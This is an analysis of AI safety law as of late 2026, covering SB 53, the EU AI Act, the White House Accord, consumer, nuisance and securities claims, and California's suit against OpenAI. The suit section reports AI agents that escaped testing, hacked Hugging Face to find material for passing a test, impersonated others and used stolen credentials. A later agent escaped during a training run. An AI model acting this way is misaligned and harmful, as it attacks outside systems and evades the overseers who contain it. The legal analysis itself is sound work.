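Whistleblowers are the only private parties who can sue under SB 53, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). An employee has to show that their report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove that it would have done the same without the report, by clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than "more likely than not".

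### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have sought any penalties under SB 53 by early December 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). If courts resolve ambiguities in the company's favor, developers will have another reason to write vague frameworks.

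California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, bringing one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state can still use these older laws because SB 53 does not limit rights or remedies under existing law.

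### Could federal law override the states?

A valid federal statute overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Congress had passed no such statute on AI safety by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act still stand. The Federal Trade Commission argues in a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws.

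The leading bill in Congress comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

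Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law, so negligence and product liability suits should survive. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any rule that protects people more than the federal one. Her version may have a better chance next year because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

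### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates risks as well as documentation. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These duties took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance.

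The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

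Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a Code of Practice the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signatories write a safety framework and send it, with any later updates, to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. Under the code, they should also put a board committee or another suitable independent body in charge of overseeing systemic risk.

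Signatories to the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is injured, so the code would cover some incidents that SB 53 leaves out. Developers could argue that this duty doesn't apply to incidents during research and testing before a model reaches the market, because the AI Act exempts that work.

A breach of the AI Act may also help injured people, because the EU's new product liability rules let a court presume a defect when a product breaks certain mandatory safety rules. But a claimant would have to persuade the court that a general duty to reduce systemic risk counts as such a rule.

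### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose voluntary commitments instead. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

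Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies set dates at a meeting with officials on December 3. By December 31, 2026, they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

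Nobody can enforce the Accord directly. It creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It also doesn't specify a testing method or a government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own method and auditor. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing nonprofit METR, told California's Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to get more work.

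The Accord could still gain some legal force. If a company writes its outside audit into its SB 53 framework, California's attorney general can penalize it for skipping the audit. A plaintiff in a negligence case could also cite the Accord as evidence of which precautions the industry considers practical, especially once the companies have taken them.

### Can breaking these laws prove negligence?

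A person injured by an AI system cannot collect SB 53's penalties, but may be able to use a violation in an ordinary negligence suit. Under negligence per se, breaking a safety law can establish that the defendant was careless. In the classic case, *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died in a collision while driving a buggy at night without the lights the law required. New York's highest court held that the unexcused violation was negligence in itself, but that it affected liability only if it was a cause of the accident.

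California courts presume carelessness if four conditions hold:

1. The defendant broke a statute or regulation.
2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The injury was of the kind that the law was meant to prevent.
4. The victim belonged to the group that the law was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

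Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model for help with biological weapons, then skips the test to meet a launch date. Someone uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 60 people. The victims' families would have a good argument that the developer broke SB 53 and that the law was meant to protect people like them from this kind of attack. Causation would be harder to prove, because they would have to show that the test would probably have revealed the danger, that the company would then have delayed or changed the model, and that the attacker could not easily have made the pathogen without it.

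The developer might also argue that a promise it wrote itself is not a public safety standard. The families could reply that SB 53 makes the promise binding. No appeals court seems to have decided this yet.

A family suing over one suicide would have a much weaker argument, because SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes. The argument of a company suing over a $5 million cyberattack would be somewhere in between, because the attack resembles one that the law covers but the damage is far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

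New York's RAISE Act does not create a private right to sue over a violation. Developers will argue that a negligence per se claim amounts to such a suit, and some New York judges have accepted that argument about other statutes. Plaintiffs can respond that another section of the Act preserves existing rights and remedies. If they lose on that point, they could still try to present the violation to the jury as ordinary evidence of negligence.

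Complying with either law is useful evidence for a developer but, as with industry standards, does not protect it from suits.

### May a company weaken its own framework?

In California and New York, a company can generally change its safety framework without permission. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, and it must not mislead anyone about the risks. Read literally, these rules could allow a company to drop a safeguard on March 1, release a model without it on March 2, and publish the new framework and justification on March 31. An attorney general could object that the company was still bound by the framework on its website, and the laws do not clearly settle whether it was.

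European law gives companies less freedom, because they must still assess and reduce systemic risk whatever they write in their frameworks. A developer can also bind itself by agreement, as OpenAI did with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 shows how freely a company in the United States can change its safety commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, had required the company to pause training stronger models "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety rules (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. It includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

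One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If a careful company stops while the others continue, it may lose influence over the technology without making anyone safer. The same reasoning would excuse every company in a race, which is a good argument for rules that bind them all.

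Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that the company had broken important promises that people relied on and had made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Others dispute how firm the promise was. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter conceded that an earlier description of such commitments did not explicitly mention a unilateral pause, but still thought it would be strange to assume an exception for cases where competitors kept going.

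The change was probably lawful under SB 53. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary, and in December 2025 it had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements. This suggests that a company can keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. California could argue that the policy also counts as a framework, because SB 53 defines a framework by what it does and the policy sets out how Anthropic manages catastrophic risks. Even then, Anthropic met the 30-day limit by publishing the new version and its reasons on the day the policy took effect.

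*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. So Anthropic was willing to pause without the old commitment. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act required the pause, and neither would stop Anthropic from ending it early.

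## Claims that a developer misled or endangered the public

Consumer protection laws ban businesses from deceiving the public, and a false safety announcement can break them even if nobody gets hurt. Anthropic was free to end its pause early, but it could not lawfully have announced a pause that never happened. Attorneys general have begun to use consumer protection laws against AI developers, often together with public nuisance, a much older kind of claim about dangers to a whole community. By December 2026, at least eleven states had sued OpenAI on one or both grounds.

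### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A plaintiff has to prove only one of the three.

A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. Courts generally let plaintiffs base a claim on that law even when it gives them no right to sue directly. A nonprofit could therefore ask for an injunction against a developer that failed to follow its SB 53 framework. No appeals court seems to have decided whether such a claim would succeed.

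Judges disagree about what "unfair" means. Many weigh the harm a practice causes against its benefits, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy the legislature has written into law. The California Supreme Court has not settled which test applies in consumer cases. An attorney general suing over escaped AI agents could try to meet the second, stricter test by pointing to the state's anti-hacking law.

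A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The attorney general does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed the statement and lost money. A safety board's sincere belief that the company's statements were accurate is therefore no defense to liability. It could still reduce the penalty, because judges consider willfulness when they set the amount.

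Developers may argue that a blog post about how they test models contributes to public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made a similar argument about its responses to critics who accused it of mistreating factory workers in Asia. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's press releases and letters were commercial speech because they made factual claims about its operations to its customers. The case settled before trial. A developer's assurances about secure testing look much like Nike's statements, at least when they reach people who pay for ChatGPT.

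### Checkable claims and vague praise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has used a similar standard since 1983. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about the product. Many state laws direct courts to follow the FTC's interpretations, so this standard matters even when the agency takes no action.

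In 2025, the FTC accused Workado of advertising its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test had found 53% accuracy. The company settled. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the agency opened an investigation of the whole AI industry after the Hugging Face break-in, and that the investigation could take years.

Workado's mistake was to use a number, because courts allow sellers only vague boasting, known as puffery, on the theory that reasonable people do not rely on it. In *Consumer Advocates v. Echostar* (2003), a California appeals court held that a satellite TV company's promise of "crystal clear" pictures was puffery. But it let customers sue over the promises of 50 channels and a seven-day program guide, because customers could check those numbers.

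AI developers often mix puffery with specific factual claims. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT, its board chair, Bret Taylor, replied that "safety is our highest priority", according to Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025). A court would probably treat that as puffery. Taylor also said that ChatGPT's safeguards included directing people to crisis helplines, which investigators could check by running a few hundred simulated conversations. If ChatGPT gave the helpline in only one crisis out of ten, his statement would be literally true but would probably still mislead a parent.

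A year later, an OpenAI spokesman said many other AI products lack the company's "industry-leading, age-specific protections", according to *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026). Although "industry-leading" is a boast, a lawyer could check whether competitors' products have parental controls and break reminders. OpenAI has also claimed that 90% of its teenage users use ChatGPT only for learning, building skills or productivity, which its own usage data should confirm or disprove.

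OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its own pause is harder to classify. The company said it had paused training its most capable models and would resume only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). An attorney general could use computer logs to check whether training stopped. If training resumed, showing that the company was not confident would require evidence of its state of mind, such as safety board minutes in which members objected that the safeguards were not ready.

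A developer's public statements about its safety board can be checked. If the developer advertises that an independent committee reviews every model before release, releasing one model without that review makes the advertisement false.

### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could find and exploit software flaws. Hundreds of AI agents running on those models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they were active for about two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for material that would help them pass the test. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

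California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's operating company and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's repeated assurances to the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that OpenAI nonetheless deliberately left out or removed safeguards from models in testing, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, days later.

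The most useful fact for the state may be that OpenAI learned of the two-day attack from the victim. A company can have a good reason to remove a model's safeguards, such as measuring the worst the model could do, but learning of an attack this way is hard to reconcile with an assurance of constant oversight. Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words, because "We monitor our agents" is easier to defend than a claim to monitor all of them all the time.

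Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. Such a failure would be evidence of deception if OpenAI told people that it followed those policies. The failure alone would not deceive anyone, because the public never saw the policies, but it may support the separate claim that the testing was unfair.

The complaint's introduction blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The committee could still become important because it belongs to the Foundation, which is a defendant, and Bonta's 2025 agreement with OpenAI requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI could cite a committee review of the July tests as evidence of care, but if the committee never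 heard about the tests, the state could ask why OpenAI let agents with such abilities run without the committee's knowledge.

OpenAI admitted that, by its own count, it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when the state sued, according to International Business Times UK, which also points out that the higher figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The gap would be deceptive if OpenAI had led people to believe that the 27 were all it knew about. The gap alone does not establish deception, because no general rule of consumer law requires a company to announce every failed test.

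The state also alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. This suggests that OpenAI's monitoring had improved a good deal since July, but its ability to stop a run had not improved as much.

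*Vinyas's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (Vinyas, 2026), explains how the state applies the statute to these facts. The state argues that the testing was unfair because the safeguards did not match the risk, and unlawful because it created a public nuisance. The fraud claim covers OpenAI's statements and the agents' conduct, such as impersonating others and using stolen or falsified credentials to get into outside systems.

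The most novel part of the case is the claim that an agent's lie to another company's computer is OpenAI's own fraudulent practice. OpenAI could answer that a business practice is something people at a business adopt, and that nobody there wanted the agents to impersonate anyone. California's ban on defendants blaming an autonomous AI might weaken that answer, but courts have hardly begun to interpret the ban. The claim about OpenAI's own statements is stronger.

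### What the state could win

Bonta wants an injunction against the practices, an order to end the nuisance, and restitution of money gained through unfair competition. He also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the practices, and each defendant to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation.

As under SB 53, the total depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If each reading of a misleading assurance counted as a violation, a million readings would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each deceptive communication, under this statute and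 a related one on false advertising.

The injunction may matter more. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and add other safeguards, and that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Both would take time, and Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, thought the case would probably move too slowly to have any effect unless the state asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies during the case.

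OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents act against its instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI also says it has found no other incident as severe. The two sides also dispute whether OpenAI cooperated with the state's subpoenas.

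The comparison with other labs could help OpenAI against the unfairness claim, because it suggests that nobody yet knows how to run such tests without some risk. It does not answer the deception claim, because an accident at Anthropic has no bearing on whether OpenAI described its own testing accurately. The improvements since July mainly help OpenAI argue against an injunction, which is meant to prevent future harm, but they would not cancel penalties for earlier statements.

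No court had ruled on the claims by early December, and OpenAI did not appear to have filed a formal response. The complaint leaves open the possibility that OpenAI only missed warning signs, but Bonta later wrote in a November 22 newsletter that the company "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### Can a nonprofit bring the same case?

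Two groups of nonprofits have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. They cannot collect the $2,500 penalties, which only public prosecutors can seek. Unlike the attorney general, they must also have lost money or property because of the practice to have standing. California voters added this requirement for private plaintiffs in 2004, after lawyers had filed many suits without a particular client.

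Hugging Face could probably meet that test, but it worked with OpenAI after the break-in and has not joined either suit. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI. According to Business Today, LASST bases its standing on the staff time and other resources it spent dealing with the incident.

California precedent gives this argument some support. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to a policy that threatened its mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count, which could be a problem for LASST because its work is largely legal advocacy. It will need to show that its staff also responded to the incident in other ways.

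LASST also alleges that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful because it broke California's anti-hacking law. That law mostly covers people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and OpenAI says it did not know. LASST replies that the company intentionally weakened its safeguards and then failed to supervise the agents. If true, this suggests recklessness more than knowledge, so it better supports LASST's other theory, that making outsiders bear the harm from risky tests is an unfair practice.

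In a second, much broader suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites incidents at several labs, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs write that the companies "must be stopped", and they seek only an injunction. Their lawyers include one of LASST's.

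The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". These warnings help to show unfairness because they support the argument that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. They would be a poor basis for a deception claim, because the companies disclosed the risk.

Standing will also be harder to establish here, because each plaintiff has to connect its spending to a particular defendant's conduct. For example, a plaintiff cannot count time spent on OpenAI's break-in as a loss caused by Meta.

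A judge who reached the merits would still have to decide what to order. California courts can decline to hear an unfair competition case that would require them to take over complicated economic policy or a regulator's work, and a request for an order to stop building advanced AI would give them an obvious reason to decline. An order to isolate test environments, or to have someone watch high-risk tests, would be much easier to write and enforce. That kind of remedy better fits LASST's narrower suit and Bonta's, and Bonta has no problem with standing.

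### The other states' suits over ChatGPT

Ten other states are suing mainly over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida sued first, in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed in their own state courts. Vinyas also lists a suit by Texas.

The eight states allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to be agreeable in ways that reinforce delusions, encourage self-harm and help users plan violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They also bring public nuisance claims. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that some of the states object to how OpenAI collected children's data and want it deleted.

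*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes these suits as using consumer law to challenge AI design. Consumer law gives the states several advantages over the families suing in San Francisco. It covers services as well as products, so OpenAI gains little by calling ChatGPT a service. The states can also show that an advertisement was deceptive without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. And neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protects a company's own misleading claims about what it sells.

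The states need to identify the misleading claims. If OpenAI said only that ChatGPT was safe, it will argue that this was puffery. The states also allege that OpenAI presented the chatbot as safe for children under 13, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. That claim is specific enough to check, but OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, with a parent's permission until 18. The states will need advertisements or other statements that gave parents a different impression.

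Florida also alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. If a safety board had warned about a danger and OpenAI then denied it in its advertising, the state would have strong evidence of deception. The warning would be less useful to the state if OpenAI had told users about the danger, or had fixed it before the advertising ran.

Florida's case is the broadest and the furthest along. It names Sam Altman personally, makes ten claims, including negligence and strict liability, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). The ruling suggests that the other states also have a good chance of keeping their cases in state court.

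Two weeks later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary injunction that would ban OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. He pointed to calls by Altman and others for countries to work together on AI safety, and wrote that OpenAI's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

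The request concerning minors follows fairly directly from a claim that OpenAI misled Florida's parents. The request concerning new models goes much further, because it would let one county court control research in California. The eight states make a similarly problematic demand, that OpenAI not develop self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A judge would have no accepted test for whether OpenAI had complied.

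Separate suits could also lead to different rules in each state. OpenAI can check ages differently in Iowa and Arizona, but training a different model for each state would be expensive. A strict order in one state could therefore change ChatGPT for everyone, and the risk of conflicting orders gives OpenAI a reason to seek a single settlement.

### Does public nuisance fit?

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Under California law it must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. Traditional examples include blocking a road, polluting a river and storing gunpowder near houses. Since the 1990s, states and cities have tried to extend the idea to harmful products, with mixed results.

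Dozens of states sued the cigarette companies in the 1990s to recover the cost of treating smokers, and several included nuisance claims. A federal judge in Texas dismissed that state's nuisance claim in 1997. A year later 46 states settled for more than $200 billion over 25 years. The settlement shows how much pressure many states can apply together, but very little about nuisance law. States may be applying similar pressure to social media companies. Florida and New Mexico are the only states to have rejected an $18 billion settlement with Meta over child safety, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

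Rhode Island won a public nuisance verdict against lead paint manufacturers, but the state's Supreme Court reversed it in 2008. The court held that the companies no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children, and that the state had not shown interference with a right belonging to the public as a whole. In California, an appeals court upheld a nuisance finding in *People v. ConAgra* (2017) against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies eventually settled for $305 million.

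**Opioids.** In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law does not cover the sale of lawful products. That year a California judge rejected local governments' claims against drugmakers because the governments had not proved that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. In 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco found that the pharmacy chain Walgreens had contributed to a nuisance by filling suspicious prescriptions. Ohio's Supreme Court rejected opioid nuisance claims in 2024 because a state statute had abolished them. In 2025 a federal appeals court revived a case against drug distributors under West Virginia law, and that ruling could help the state against OpenAI.

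Bonta's suit avoids the objection that defeated Rhode Island and Oklahoma, because OpenAI had not sold the experimental models and was running them itself when they broke into Hugging Face. The case therefore looks more like a factory leaking chemicals than a company selling paint. In any case, California courts ask whether the defendant helped to create the nuisance, and do not require it to have been in control when the harm occurred.

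Bonta will have a harder time showing that the public was affected. A break-in at one company mainly harms that company, and the attacks on other systems were separate events with separate victims. The state therefore argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone in California who uses a device connected to the internet. The gunpowder cases support treating a danger as a nuisance before anything explodes, but the people at risk in those cases lived next to the powder. A judge may want evidence that OpenAI's agents could realistically have damaged a hospital or a power grid.

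OpenAI can also argue that its tests serve the public, since developers need to know what a model can do before they release it. The state can answer that the potential harm outweighs the value of testing *unsafely*. That answer seems right if better isolation would have required only some money and a few weeks, but it is less convincing if the safer tests would have missed the dangerous behavior.

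The nuisance claims over ChatGPT look weaker. Like opioids, ChatGPT is lawful and harms some individuals while helping many others, and the states would have to connect OpenAI's conduct to a community-wide problem. OpenAI keeps more control over its product than a drugmaker does, because ChatGPT runs on its servers and it can change the chatbot quickly. But a judge could reasonably conclude that harms to individuals, even a large number of them, should be handled through separate injury claims.

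If Bonta loses on nuisance, he also loses the part of his Unfair Competition Law claim that depends on it, but the deception and unfairness claims can continue. If he wins, the court can order OpenAI to abate the nuisance, which means ending the danger. The lead paint companies, for example, had to pay toward removing paint from old houses. OpenAI might have to let an outside expert inspect its test environments before each high-risk test. OpenAI could object that it has already fixed the problem, leaving nothing to abate. The state's best evidence against that objection would be the agent that ran for two more hours in September.

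## Claims that a developer misled investors about safety

The states suing OpenAI are trying to protect the people who use ChatGPT. Investors can challenge the same kind of statement because a false assurance about safety may have led them to pay too much for a developer's shares. Federal law gives them two main ways to sue. Rule 10b-5 covers almost any misleading statement connected with buying or selling shares. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers only the registration statement, which a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public.

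### What Rule 10b-5 requires

Investors usually bring securities fraud claims under Rule 10b-5. An investor must prove that the defendant intentionally or recklessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the investor relied on it and lost money as a result. The statement must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important.

The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not break the rule. A developer that never says anything about testing therefore has a good defense if its model fails a safety test. But if it tells investors that the model passed two tests and omits that it failed a third, it has told a half-truth, and they can sue.

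Intent is often the hardest part of these claims to establish. A 1995 reform requires investors to allege facts that create a "strong inference" of intent or recklessness. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. The reform also freezes discovery while a motion to dismiss is pending, which Mondaq's *The SEC Approves Mandatory Arbitration Provisions In IPO-ing Companies' Charters And Bylaws* (2025) lists as an advantage for companies that stay in court rather than requiring arbitration. Investors therefore have to make a strong case about what executives knew before they can demand a safety board's minutes, and they often depend on former employees, leaks or documents from other lawsuits to do so.

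Reliance is easier to prove when shares trade on an exchange. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts can presume that the market price reflects a company's public statements, so investors who never read those statements can still sue as a class. Investors in a private developer usually have to prove that they relied on what it told them.

### Why Section 11 is easier for investors

A company that sells shares to the public is liable under Section 11 if its registration statement contained a material error when it took effect, even if everyone at the company believed the statement was true. Investors usually don't have to prove that they relied on the error. Section 11 also covers the omission of material facts that SEC rules required the company to disclose, and those rules call for a discussion of the main risks.

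Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $50 and writes in its registration statement that an independent committee reviewed every model before release, but an employee had accidentally left two models off the committee's list. The share price falls to $35 when the omission becomes public. A Rule 10b-5 claim would probably fail because nobody intended to deceive. Under Section 11, buyers who still hold their shares could claim $15 per share, or up to $1.5 billion in total. If the developer proved that $5 of the fall came from a general slump in technology shares, it would owe $10 per share.

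Directors, the executives who sign the document, and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable. Unlike the company, they have a defense if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968), a federal judge in New York rejected this defense for an outside director who had joined the board of a bowling alley builder about a month before its offering. He had relied on what the company's officers told him and checked almost nothing himself.

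Whether an investigation is reasonable depends partly on the director's role. In the example, members of the review committee would find it hard to defend themselves, because they could have compared the list of released models with their own minutes. A director with no role in safety might have more reason to trust the committee. Section 11 gives directors a personal reason to check what the company tells investors about its safety board.

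### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and sold 980 million shares at $83 each the following month, according to the Associated Press. Risks took up 93 of the statement's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June, had 38 pages on risks.

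Anthropic told investors that frontier AI companies must invest in safety. It defines its "Company Purpose" as developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit and uses the term 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). But it also told investors, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose."

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but not to slow down unless the whole industry does. He also complains that Anthropic plays down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This complaint is about emphasis, and a company can describe a risk more mildly than its critics would without making a material error.

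Many statements about safety begin with "we believe". In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not violate Section 11 just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume about the basis for the opinion. If a developer wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" after its own safety board had unanimously concluded the opposite, investors would have a good argument that the developer should have disclosed the board's conclusion.

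Anthropic also disclosed who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, while the seven co-founders jointly hold a single voting share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Investors who knew this when they bought would struggle to claim that the company had misled them about how much influence they would have. The trustees are not directors, so Section 11 does not list them as liable, although a related provision covers anyone who controls a liable company.

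Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that people could sue it over harm caused by its models and that it might not have enough insurance. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the filing's summary of risks adds that the company's contracts might not protect it sufficiently.

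The public can also see how the document changed. In The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer compared all seven drafts and found that Anthropic had removed superlatives and added caveats to its revenue figures. He attributes these edits to comments from SEC staff, which were not yet public. Investors cannot sue over a draft under Section 11, but published drafts could be used as evidence in a lawsuit over any offering. If a company deleted a warning about a specific danger and that danger soon caused an accident, the investors' lawyers would ask why the warning was deleted.

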